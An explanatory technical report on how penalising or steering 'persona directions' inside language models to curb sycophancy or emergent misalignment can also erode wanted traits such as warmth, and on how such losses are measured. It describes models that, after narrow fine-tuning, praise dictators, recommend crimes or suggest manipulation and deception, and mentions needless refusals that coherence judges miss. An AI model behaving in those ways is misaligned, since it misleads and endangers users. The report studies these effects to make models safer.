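# Loss of Legitimate Behaviour When Training Penalises Persona Directions in Language Models

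## Persona directions and the methods that restrain them

Developers of large language models shape the manner of a model's answers as well as their content, and changing one trait can alter another. Suppose a developer's model is sycophantic, meaning that it flatters users and agrees with them when they are wrong. The developer finds a pattern in the model's internal numbers that strengthens as its answers grow more sycophantic, and penalises that pattern when training the next version. The new version stops flattering users, but when one writes that she is panicking about a presentation tomorrow, it tells her to practise her slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The old version would have first acknowledged that this sounded stressful. This scenario is hypothetical, but the two replies come from Lambert's (2026) textbook on the later stages of model training, *Reinforcement Learning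 from Human Feedback*, where they illustrate a blunt style and a warm one.

The curt reply contains no error, so a test of factual knowledge would not count it as a fault. It is still a collateral loss, meaning a drop in wanted behaviour caused by an intervention against an unwanted trait.

### Activations, layers and projections

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds its own contribution to the numbers. The list at a given layer is the token's activation at that layer. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an openly available model with 48 layers and 5,120 numbers in each activation.

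Such a list is a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions, and a direction in that space specifies how much each number changes relative to the others. Many human concepts correspond to directions. Lambert traces the idea to Word2vec, an early system for representing words as lists of numbers, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a result close to "queen". A persona direction, or persona vector, is a direction along which a character trait grows stronger or weaker.

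The projection measures how far an activation extends along a direction. If *h* is the activation and *v* is a direction of length one, the projection is *v·h*, the sum of the products of their matching entries. In a toy model with two numbers per token, the activation (3, 4) has a projection of 3 on the direction (1, 0). Removing that direction leaves (0, 4), which preserves what the model encoded in the second number but erases everything it encoded in the first, including anything worth keeping.

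Projections can also be used to measure a trait. According to Lambert, the projection at the last token of a prompt predicts how strongly the trait will appear in the answer, before the model begins to write it. Nadaf cautions that the correlations in the original evidence came mostly from differences between types of prompt, and that they shrank once the researchers controlled for prompt type. Projections are therefore better at detecting large differences between situations than small ones within a single situation.

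### How researchers extract a persona direction

The usual procedure comes from Runjin Chen and four colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025. Lambert describes it in full, and Tang, Murillo and colleagues ran it unmodified on three models in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026).

The method starts with the name of a trait and a short description, such as "excessive agreeableness and flattery" for sycophancy. A capable language model turns the description into pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. One prompt in each pair elicits the trait and the other suppresses it. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), which treats styles of reasoning as personas, pairs "Respond like a strategic planner" with "Do not plan or outline".

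The target model then answers the same questions under both prompts. *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of steering in short-answer writing and marking, uses 20 questions. Since a model may not follow its instructions, a second model, the judge, gives each answer a trait expression score from 0 to 100. *Persona Matters* keeps an answer only if it scores at least 50 for both the trait and coherence. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which extracts a direction for altruism, keeps a pair only if the answer meant to show the trait scores at least 50 and the opposing answer scores below 50.

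For each remaining answer, the researcher records the activations at every layer and averages them over the tokens of the answer. A second average, over all the answers in each group, gives two points per layer. The persona direction is the difference between them:

*v* = (mean activation of trait-showing answers) − (mean activation of trait-suppressing answers)

Both groups answered the same questions, so the subject matter largely cancels out. The remainder is everything that differs consistently between the groups, which may include more than the trait.

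The researcher then tests the direction by steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the activation at every token as the model generates text, *h* ← *h* + α*v*. The trait should strengthen when α is positive and weaken when α is negative. For a direction representing evil, Lambert describes slightly less ethical advice at α = 0.5, suggestions of manipulation and deception at 1.5, and extreme content with apparent enthusiasm at 2.5. The final vector comes from the layer where steering has the strongest effect, which varies by trait and model. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Tang and colleagues steered sycophancy at layer 20 and hallucination, the invention of facts, at layer 16. A successful test shows that the direction influences the trait but does not rule out effects on other behaviour.

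Several papers change the comparison used to find a persona direction. *BILLY* (2025), a method for combining professional personas in creative writing, contrasts each persona with a neutral prompt ("You are a helpful assistant") instead of an opposite one. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) collected answers from models playing 275 roles and subtracted the average over the roles from the average for the model's default manner. The result is a direction for how assistant-like the model is at a given moment. Nadaf generates an answer once and has the model process it twice, once after a prompt that presents the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that presents the same speaker as cautious. Because the answer is identical both times, the difference reflects who the model has been told is speaking. Nadaf also keeps a small subspace of four directions per subject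 area, while the standard procedure keeps one direction.

The choice of comparison matters to the developer because it affects how much legitimate behaviour the direction includes. A sycophancy direction found by comparing sycophantic responses with responses to instructions to be harsh would presumably include more of the model's warmth than one found by comparing them with its ordinary responses.

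These directions also exist well before a developer tries to restrain them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracts them from early pretraining checkpoints and finds that they still steer the finished model. The model may therefore already use these directions for other purposes when a developer penalises them.

### Emergent misalignment

The usual reason for restraining a persona direction is emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. In the original experiment, as Nadaf recounts, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The size of the original effect depended heavily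 on the questions, with misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe emergent misalignment as "broad (yet uneven)" in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*.

One explanation for why training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour more broadly is that the model adopts a persona. Competently written bad advice is evidence about the kind of author who writes it, and the model shifts towards that author on every subject. A rival explanation is that the broad change is a by-product of optimisation, because some of the weight changes that serve the narrow task happen to affect unrelated behaviour too. If the persona explanation is right, a developer could block movement along the persona direction and still teach the narrow task.

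The effect can be large, but it is not universal. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on wrong financial advice and saw misaligned answers to unrelated questions rise from none to 40%. When Nadaf fine-tuned models on code, those trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 1.8 to 5.2% of the time and the educational controls 4.5 to 8.0%, the reverse of the original ordering. Nadaf also cites a 2026 report by Schreiber and Goldstein that emergent misalignment largely fails to reproduce across open-weight models.

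### Five interventions

| Intervention | What it changes | When it acts | Sign along an unwanted trait | Direction regularisation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction penalty | The training loss, and through it the weights | Every step of fine-tuning | Against increases, or towards a set level | Yes |
| Removal during training | The activations, whose projection becomes zero | Every forward pass of fine-tuning | Neither plus nor minus: the component is deleted | Yes |
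| Preventative steering | The activations, by a fixed amount | Fine-tuning only | Plus | Yes |
| Inference-time subtraction | The activations, by a fixed amount | Text generation | Minus | No |
| Capping | The activations, only when the projection crosses a threshold | Text generation | Minus, down to a ceiling | No |

A direction penalty adds a term to the quantity that training minimises. Ustaomeroglu and Qu apply theirs to sparse autoencoder latents, the units of an auxiliary network that splits activations into many, mostly interpretable, features. They selected 20 latents by steering: each had to induce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. For a latent that rises with misalignment, the term is

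penalty = max(0, *z* − *z*₀)²

where *z* is the latent's reading in the model under training and *z*₀ its reading in a frozen copy of the original. Training minimises the task loss plus λ times the sum of these terms, averaged over the tokens of the training answers. If the original reads 2 and the current model reads 5, the penalty is 9; if the current model reads 1, it is zero. For latents that fall with misalignment, the subtraction runs the other way.

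A one-sided penalty of this kind resists increases in a trait but does not push the model below its starting point. The developer in the opening case wanted less sycophancy than the original model had, and so needed a lower reference level. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) sets a level for each question by pairing the prompt with a matched counterpart and using the original model's projection on the counterpart as the target. Another term uses the counterpart to guide the part of the activation outside the persona direction.

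Like direction regularisation, KL regularisation restrains fine-tuning by adding a term to the loss, but this term penalises changes in the model's output probabilities and does not involve an internal direction. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) applies the penalty only to outputs under a reference prompt.

Removal during training is stricter than a penalty. On every forward pass of the fine-tune, Nadaf subtracts the activation's whole component in the persona subspace (for a single direction, *h* ← *h* − (*v·h*)*v*), so the optimiser trains a model that cannot use that subspace. Deleting it from the activations matters, because when Nadaf deleted the same subspace from the weight updates instead, broad misalignment stayed at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without this filter.

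In preventative steering, the developer adds the unwanted trait's direction during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. While the vector is present, it supplies the shift that the training data would otherwise force into the weights, so the data puts less pressure on the weights to produce it. Subtracting the direction during fine-tuning can backfire. Nadaf reports that when Drake and Eberstadt (2026) did this with a persona direction, broad misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%. They attribute the rise to the optimiser compensating for the subtraction. The result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model with a single training run per condition.

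At inference time, subtraction does what its sign suggests: *h* ← *h* − α*v* at each generated token, whether or not the trait is present at that moment. Capping is conditional. Lu and colleagues use the rule

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(*v·h* − τ, 0)

which sets a floor τ under a wanted direction, in their case the assistant-like one. With τ at 2, a projection of 3 passes untouched, and a projection of 0.5 receives an extra 1.5 along *v*. Replacing "min" with "max" turns the floor into a ceiling, which is the form that suits an unwanted trait. They found that capping had to act at several layers at once to be useful, and chose 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

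Direction regularisation covers any training-time method that limits how far fine-tuning moves a model along a chosen direction, including the penalty, removal during training and preventative steering. Preventative steering fits the definition least well, since it reduces the pressure to move without preventing movement. Subtraction and capping at inference do not change the weights, so their results are indirect evidence about training. They cannot show whether a restrained model still learns its task, or whether optimisation bypasses the restraint. Such a bypass occurred when Chen and colleagues penalised changes in projection and the model came to represent the trait along other directions.

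The effect of removing a subspace depends on when it is removed. Nadaf removed one throughout fine-tuning, which reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of judged answers to zero. Removing the same subspace at generation time, from a model that was already misaligned, eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment. Since the benefits differ this much, there is little reason to assume that both methods cause the same loss of legitimate behaviour.

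### Three kinds of collateral loss

The curt reply in the opening case shows the loss of a wanted trait. Such traits include warmth, sensible refusal and the ability to write a convincing villain, and general tests can easily miss their loss. Tang and colleagues found that preventative steering changed how readily models complied with harmful requests even where their answers stayed as coherent as before. The change mostly made the models safer, but coherence measures would not have detected a change in either direction.

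A model loses general capability when its knowledge, reasoning or instruction following gets worse on tasks unrelated to the trait. Lu and colleagues checked for this with standard benchmarks in general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. They added a test of emotional intelligence because they suspected that capping might weaken such "soft skills", which shows that a capability can be hard to separate from a trait.

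The remaining loss, which arises only in training, is that the model fails to learn what the developer set out to teach. Under Nadaf's removal, the model's adherence to its narrow task fell from 0.902 to zero. But that task was to give bad advice, and Nadaf scored adherence on the same alignment scale as the broad misalignment, so anything that improved the answers in general would necessarily lower the task score. A harmless task does not conflict with the restraint in this way. A model fine-tuned on a benign task under the same removal fully retained that task, though Nadaf does not count this as independent evidence either.

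## How a shared direction carries wanted behaviour away

A developer who penalises sycophancy may unintentionally reduce warmth as well if the directions for the two traits are not at right angles. A calculation with a single activation shows by how much.

### The loss in a simple model

Let *v* be the unwanted direction and *w* the wanted one, both of length one. Their product *v·w* is then the cosine of the angle between them: 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Let *h*∗ be the activation that the task alone would choose. With a direction penalty of strength λ, training minimises

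½|*h* − *h*∗|² + (λ/2)(*v·h*)²

The first term grows as the activation departs from what suits the task, and the second as it extends along the unwanted direction. At the minimum their slopes cancel:

(*h* − *h*∗) + λ(*v·h*)*v* = 0

Taking the product with *v* gives *v·h* = (*v·h*∗)/(1 + λ), and substituting this back gives

*h* = *h*∗ − [λ/(1 + λ)](*v·h*∗)*v*

The activation has moved only along *v*. But *w* lies partly along *v* too, so the reading on *w* changes by

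−[λ/(1 + λ)](*v·h*∗)(*v·w*)

If λ = 4, *v·h*∗ = 2 and *v·w* = 0.6, the penalty lowers the unwanted reading from 2 to 0.4, a fall of 1.6, and changes the wanted reading by −0.8 × 2 × 0.6 = −0.96. Because the cosine is 0.6, the wanted reading falls 60% as much as the unwanted one at every λ. A weaker penalty therefore preserves more warmth only by leaving more sycophancy. As λ grows without limit, the unwanted reading approaches zero and the loss on *w* approaches 1.2, the same loss as deleting the component along *v* outright.

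Less wanted behaviour is lost if the penalty applies to the change from the original model instead of the projection itself. The formula then includes only the shift along *v* that the task requires. If the original model's reading on *v* was already 1.5, the required shift is a further 0.5, and the reading on *w* falls by 0.24. However, this penalty does not remove the original model's sycophancy.

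The task term above penalises movement equally in every direction. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, drop that assumption for steering at generation time. They define collateral damage as the expected squared change in the activation's alignment with meaningful directions other than the target, and give more weight to directions the model uses heavily on ordinary text. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, accuracy on six benchmarks fell as this quantity rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9.

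Unequal penalties also matter in training. Suppose the fine-tuning data contain many warm answers, so that the loss gains a term (μ/2)(*w*·(*h* − *h*∗))² for any departure from the wanted reading. With μ = 4 and the other numbers unchanged, the fall on *w* shrinks from 0.96 to about 0.25, because the optimiser strengthens the part of *w* that lies outside *v*. The unwanted reading settles at 0.52 instead of 0.4. By this calculation, the traits most at risk are those the fine-tuning data never exercise, because no term in the loss penalises changes to them.

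This analysis covers one activation at one layer. In a real model, nonlinear operations in later layers can enlarge, cancel or reverse a small shift. Training also changes activations only indirectly, by adjusting weights. The same weights process every token, so a change that suits one kind of text can damage another. Training can also rebuild warmth along a different direction, much as the model that Chen and colleagues penalised rebuilt the unwanted trait. The formula therefore gives the initial pressure on the wanted behaviour, which may differ a good deal from how much of that behaviour is lost by the end of training.

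### Why two directions overlap

A cosine of 0.6 can have more than one cause. The two behaviours may share a representation. For example, a feature that tracks what the user hopes to hear could make an answer both kinder and more flattering, and suppressing it would weaken both qualities. Personality traits do seem to share structure. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) extracted directions for the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and found that they share a low-dimensional subspace. But the team extracted the directions from texts labelled high or low in each trait, and such texts can differ in other ways, which could also make the directions overlap.

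The overlap may therefore come from the researcher's contrast rather than the model, for instance if the contrasting answers are brusque. Suppose the model has a sycophancy direction *s* at right angles to its warmth direction *w*, and the procedure returns *v* = 0.8*s* + 0.6*w*. The cosine with *w* is again 0.6, and the penalty again causes a loss of 0.96. Better-matched prompts would recover *s*, and penalising *s* would not affect *w*.

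Later layers can also couple the effects of directions that are distinct where the developer intervenes. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this problem in steering several personality traits at once. A shift at one layer moves the activations at later layers away from those on which the researchers trained the later directions, and the text becomes incoherent. The researchers therefore trained each later direction on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations already shifted by the earlier directions. Fine-tuning also moves activations, so a direction extracted beforehand may presumably come to represent something different as the weights change.

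A researcher can test whether the prompts are the cause by rebuilding the direction from examples matched in tone. Nadaf's method rules out differences in wording by using the same answer on both sides of the contrast. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses a check that takes less work, the cosine between each pair's activation difference and the averaged direction. Low cosines suggest that the pairs differ in inconsistent ways, but high cosines don't rule out a problem with the prompts, because a difference in tone that runs through every pair would also produce them.

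A different experiment is needed to tell whether directions rely on a shared representation or only have an overlap that can be removed. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) starts with directions for three mechanisms of empathy, regresses each on the other two and keeps only the remainder. It then rescales the remainder to the original direction's length, steers with it and compares its effects with those of the full direction. If the remainder no longer changes the trait it targets, the full direction's effect on that trait came from the part it shared with the other two.

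Detecting coupling in later layers requires tracing the shift forward. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) do this with a linear map *W*, learned from ordinary text, that takes the activation at the steered layer and predicts the activation four or five layers later. They also train a probe *r* that detects the other behaviour at the later layer. The forecast side effect of steering along *v* is *Wv·r*. The table gives the expected result of each test for a single cause, though a real case may combine several.

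| Cause of the link | Rebuild *v* from prompts matched in tone | Steer with *v* after removing its part along *w* | Follow *w* through the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared representation | Overlap remains | The unwanted trait responds much less | *w* shifts at the steered layer |
| Mismatched prompts | Overlap shrinks | The unwanted trait still responds; *w* stays put | *w* shifts at the steered layer |
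| Coupling in later layers | Little overlap before or after | *w* still shifts | *w* shifts only further on |

### Why a low cosine does not prove safety

Developers often skip these tests and check only the cosine between two directions. Ong and colleagues tested how well that cosine predicts side effects. In each of three models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, they steered about 50 behaviours one at a time and had a judge model score 67 behaviours on a four-point scale. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a statistically significant side effect. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, whereas random directions moved scores by about 0.007 points. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in these effects, and the best of five alternative measures explained 23%. The cosine with the refusal direction, a common safety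 check, had no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal.

No measure of this kind could have done well, because a cosine is symmetric. If it predicts that steering towards A raises B, it must also predict that steering towards B raises A. But in 18 to 26% of the pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The simple model above has the same defect because it relies on *v·w*, which is also symmetric. The propagation map did better than the cosine. For the tenth of side effects it predicted to be strongest, it gave the right sign in 68 to 78% of cases, against 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

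Steering tended to make answers either more elaborate, with more initiative and explanation, or more terse, and this broad pattern accounted for roughly 64% of the variance in the side effects. A general shift towards terseness could explain the curt reply to the user who was panicking about her presentation, even if the sycophancy direction contained little warmth.

Cosines are even harder to interpret when the directions come from different layers, as they often do under the usual procedure. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) argues that five traits reduce to one axis of agency, yet reports a cosine of only 0.074 between the vectors for autonomy and tool use. These vectors come from layers 22 and 21, and the paper cautions against interpreting such comparisons directly. Similarly, some directions for social or professional roles reduce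 sycophancy even though they have little geometric overlap with the sycophancy direction.

A high cosine does not prove harm either. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), directions extracted from different datasets had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 in Qwen-3.5 9B, but steering had no effect on the behaviour. Sometimes the geometry does roughly predict the side effect. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model towards nervousness also increased carelessness, as the positive correlation between the two vectors implied, but carelessness rose only 18% as much as nervousness.

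### Why subtracting need not mirror adding

Most of this evidence comes from adding a direction to a finished model, but a developer who wants less of a trait needs to know what happens when the model's projection onto that direction falls. *Persona Vectors in Games* tested both adding and subtracting a direction. The researchers built their altruism direction from answers to 50 moral dilemmas, each posed with five prefixes that encouraged altruism and five that encouraged self-interest. They added β times the direction at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, with β between −5 and 5, while the model played six economic games.

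In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to a player who has no say. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 at β = 3. Subtracting the direction had a much smaller effect. Choices became slightly more selfish as β fell to −2, but below that offers rose again in both this game and the Ultimatum Game, where the other player can reject the split and leave both with nothing. The reversal begins near the edge of the usable range, since answers lose coherence at high strengths and the researchers confined most of their analysis to values between −3 and 3.

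They offer two explanations. The unsteered model behaved much as it did under the selfish prefixes, so there may have been little altruism to remove. Alternatively, selfishness may have its own direction rather than being the negative of altruism. Under either explanation, finding that a model becomes warmer when sycophancy is amplified does not show how much warmth it would lose if training suppressed sycophancy.

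The unsteered model's projections on the altruism direction were also negative. The simple model's penalty term, (*v·h*)², is smallest when the projection is zero, so using it to suppress altruism here would have pushed the model towards more altruism. A one-sided penalty that applied only to positive projections would have avoided this.

Steering also changed the model's words and its choices by different amounts. In the Apology Game, the model has cost the other player $100 and decides how much to repay. Raising β from 0 to 5 tripled the judge's altruism rating but raised the payment by only 50%. With a forgiveness direction, stronger steering led the judge to rate the model's answers as more forgiving, but it made the model more cautious with money in the Trust Game, where it typically sent about $30 to a partner who had betrayed it. Two traits that are linked in a judge's ratings may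 therefore be linked only in how the model talks, and not in what it does.

In a larger audit, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of 19 general traits, including sycophancy, sarcasm and the Big Five. They added both vectors at layer 20 with a coefficient of 2.5 each, and compared each trait's score out of 100 with its best score when steered alone. In 64 pairs, both traits still scored at least 50 and neither lost more than 20 points. In 67 pairs, one trait dominated and the other lost more than 20 points. In the remaining 40, both lost more than 20 points.

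The outcome depended on whether the model already showed the traits without steering. Zeng and colleagues call a trait natural if it scores at least 70 without steering and gains no more than 10 from it, and steerable if it starts lower and gains at least 10. All 40 mutual collapses occurred among the 120 pairs in which both traits were steerable. Of the 48 pairs with one trait of each kind, 26 combined well and 22 had one trait dominate. All three pairs of natural traits combined well.

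This suggests that a model's default behaviour withstands interference better than behaviour produced only by steering. If so, a model that is warm by default may be more likely to stay warm. But only three of the 19 traits were natural in this model, so the evidence is thin. The audit also does not identify what caused the collapses. Two vectors at full strength can move an activation further than one, and the audit had no control using random vectors of the same length, so some collapses may be due to the size of the push rather than the traits. Zeng and colleagues did not test negative coefficients systematically, so the audit provides little evidence about suppression.

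### Removing the wanted part from the direction

A developer who knows which behaviour to protect can try to take it out of the direction before applying any penalty. Orthogonalisation subtracts from *v* its part along *w* and rescales the remainder to length one:

*v*′ = (*v* − (*v·w*)*w*) / |*v* − (*v·w*)*w*|

*FOCUS* (2026) applies this step to expert personas, removing a general-expert direction from the direction for each specialist field. In the worked example, *v* − 0.6*w* has length √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, so the new direction has a cosine of 0.8 with *v* and 0 with *w*. To first order, a penalty on the new direction does not change the reading on *w* at the layer where the penalty acts, although later layers may still alter the behaviour.

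Penalising *v*′ instead of *v* gives weaker control of the unwanted trait. Suppose *h*∗ has a reading of 2 on both *w* and *v*. Its reading on *v*′ is then (2 − 0.6 × 2)/0.8 = 1, which a penalty with λ = 4 reduces to 0.2. The reading on *v* falls from 2 to 1.36, compared with 0.4 under the original penalty. Even a stronger penalty on *v*′ cannot reduce the reading on *v* below 1.2, because *w* contributes 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

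Whether the remaining 1.2 matters depends on how the overlap arose. If brusque contrast prompts put warmth into *v*, the remainder is warmth, which the developer should want to keep. If the two traits share a representation, the remainder is both warmth and sycophancy. If the link arises only in later layers, there is little overlap to subtract, so the procedure hardly changes the outcome.

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) extends the idea to several traits at once, using a transformation that lets steering one trait change only that trait's coordinate. The paper presents this as removing the interference between related concepts such as coordination and power. However, the transformation guarantees only that the coordinates are independent at the steered layer, so steering one trait may still affect behaviour associated with another.

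Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, found that making trait directions orthogonal did not stop steering one trait from changing others. They reduced the cosines between the Big Five directions to nearly zero in Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B, then measured the gap in each trait between steering up and steering down on a five-point scale. In Llama, steering openness with the original directions changed openness by 3.1 points and neuroticism by 3.5 in the opposite direction; with the orthogonal directions, the changes were 2.9 and 3.0. The largest side effect of steering agreeableness grew from 2.8 to 3.1. Orthogonal directions also made the text less fluent. For openness, fluency fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering up and from 3.8 to 2.8 when steering down, though the baseline fluency figures come from an earlier paper. Bhandari and colleagues conclude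 that the model needed the shared components they removed to write fluently.

These experiments steered models that were already trained. Orthogonalisation has a further weakness in fine-tuning, because a penalty on *v*′ does not stop the model from moving along *w*. If the training data reward flattery, the optimiser can still increase sycophancy through whatever part of it lies along *w*.

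## How the costs are measured

Bhandari and colleagues detected the loss of fluency only because they scored fluency as well as personality. A claim that restraining a persona direction is harmless applies only to the behaviours that researchers tested.

### Benchmarks of general capability

MMLU contains about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from law to physics. The model only has to pick one of four letters, so the score reflects knowledge and provides almost no evidence about longer answers.

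GSM8K is a set of primary-school arithmetic word problems. The scorer compares the final number with the correct one. Models normally write out several steps first, so badly broken text lowers the score, but the tone of the steps does not affect it.

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes its 541 prompts, which contain 25 types of these instructions. The test leaves out instructions like "write with a funny tone" because the standard for following them is unclear, so a model that can no longer be funny on request loses no points. The program also doesn't check whether the answer is correct. One prompt requires the model to say who built the first artificial ice rink, in less than 487 words, and a short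 wrong answer would pass the length check.

IFEval's strict score applies each check to the answer as written. The loose score also accepts an answer that passes once the program has removed asterisks, the first line or the last line, so an opening such as "Sure, here it is:" need not cause a failure. A model could therefore raise its strict score by dropping friendly openings, even though this makes it less warm. FollowBench, which *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses alongside IFEval, includes instructions about style, but it relies on a judge model to score them.

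EQ-Bench tests emotional understanding. In its original version, the model reads a short dialogue and rates how strongly a character feels each of several emotions, and the scorer compares the ratings with reference values. A model can recognise an emotion without responding to it kindly. For example, the curt model could rate the user's panic accurately and still tell her to stop overthinking it.

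### Judged coherence and the fine-tuning task

Researchers usually assess whole answers by asking a judge model to rate their coherence. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) instructs its judge to give 0 to text that is not valid English, 50 to a rambling answer and 100 to one that shows clear understanding and no confusion. The judge must disregard whether the answer is correct. Under these instructions, a curt reply or a needless refusal can score 100.

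A coherent answer may be off-topic, so some researchers score relevance separately. In *What Can We Actually Steer* (Bas and Novak, 2025), inference-time steering gave a mean relevance of 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two ways of prompting the model to show the same behaviours. Coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting.

Training loss measures how improbable the training answers are under the model, averaged over all their tokens. Few of those tokens express warmth, so the average may hardly change if the model becomes less warm. When training includes a direction penalty, researchers should report the task loss separately from the penalty term, because their sum can rise even if the model learns the task equally well. If the training answers show the unwanted trait, a higher task loss may be a sign that the penalty is working.

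Success on new examples of the fine-tuning task is a more direct test of whether the restraint blocks learning. The results are hard to interpret when the task conflicts with the restraint, as in Nadaf's experiment with bad advice, and they do not show how the model behaves outside the task.

### Tests of wanted behaviour

None of these measures shows whether a model has kept a particular wanted trait. A test for that trait is not enough on its own, because a model can often get a perfect score by behaving the same way in every case. Each test therefore needs to be paired with one that penalises uniform behaviour.

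| Wanted behaviour | Test | Counterpart | What the test alone would reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmless requests that look harmful | Share answered, e.g. how to kill a frozen computer process | Share of truly harmful requests refused | Answering everything |
| Agreement with users who are right | Share of users' correct claims endorsed | Share of users' false claims corrected | Agreeing with everyone |
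| Fidelity to a fictional character | Judge's rating of how well the dialogue fits the character's description | Whether the model drops the role when the user needs real advice | Never leaving the role |

Suppose a model endorses 90% of users' correct claims and 60% of their false ones. After training with a sycophancy penalty, it endorses 60% of the correct claims and 30% of the false ones. Its sycophancy on false claims has halved, but the gap between the two rates is still 30 points, so the model disagrees more often but is no better at telling correct claims from false ones.

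Averaging many such tests into one score can hide a loss. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports a preliminary test of seven dimensions of alignment after harmful fine-tuning. The overall score did not change, although two dimensions had clearly shifted.

Results can also depend on whether the model reasons before it answers. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step, on medical advice of which up to three-quarters was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share increased. Reasoning might hide a loss of warmth in the same way, so it makes sense to test for that loss with reasoning both on and off.

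### Coherence can collapse while benchmarks barely move

Izawa and colleagues tested whether standard benchmarks would reveal the damage that steering does to text. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", a defeatist. They extracted the persona directions by the usual procedure, then added or subtracted them at a range of strengths during generation. For each persona, the model answered 20 new questions under ten system prompts, five that called for the trait and five that did not. GPT-4.1-mini scored the 200 answers for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers averaged the results over five runs. They also measured MMLU, IFEval and perplexity, which here means how improbable the steered model's text is under the unsteered model.

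MMLU fell by no more than 0.5% for every persona except the hallucinating one, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent. IFEval declined modestly, but coherence collapsed at lower strengths. Perplexity roughly followed coherence in Llama and had no clear relation to it in Qwen. Amplifying a trait damaged the text sooner and more abruptly than suppressing it, though strong suppression also reduced coherence.

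In one example, Qwen was steered towards humour while answering a question about how to recycle household items, with a system prompt that also called for humour. The answer scored 78 for coherence without steering, 46 at α = 1 and 11 at α = 1.5. At α = 2.5 it scored 0.3 and consisted largely of the word "like". The humour score also fell, from 91 at α = 1 to 56 at α = 2.5, despite the steering. A low trait score can therefore mean that the text has become incoherent, and a researcher who did not check coherence might mistake this for successful suppression.

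The stable MMLU scores probably reflected knowledge the models had retained. Length is a likely reason for the difference, because small errors can accumulate over a long answer but have little room to do so when a model only chooses a letter.

The judge seems reliable enough to support the main finding. Three people compared pairs of answers and agreed with its coherence scores 91.7% of the time. But each pair contrasted an answer scoring above 80 with one scoring between 10 and 30, so the check does not show that the judge can detect small declines.

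### Steering three attention heads

Izawa and colleagues attribute the collapse to steering in the residual stream, where steering is usually applied. The residual stream is the running total of every layer's output, so it carries much that is unrelated to the persona, and they suspect that steering amplifies some of it. They instead steer the components that produce the persona, before the output of those components is added to the stream.

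These components are attention heads, units that work in parallel within a layer and bring in information from other tokens. To choose a layer, the researchers compared the persona directions at successive layers. The direction changed sharply at layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, then stayed stable. They scored each head in that layer by taking the dot product of its contribution to the persona direction and the combined contribution of all the layer's heads. In each model, three heads stood out across the personas. The researchers steered these heads, except for hallucination in Qwen, where they steered three heads in layer 19.

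To check that the high-scoring heads in Qwen mattered, they set those heads' outputs to zero while the prompt called for the trait. The trait score fell sharply, while coherence and MMLU scores held steady. Zeroing random heads did not cause the same drop in the trait score.

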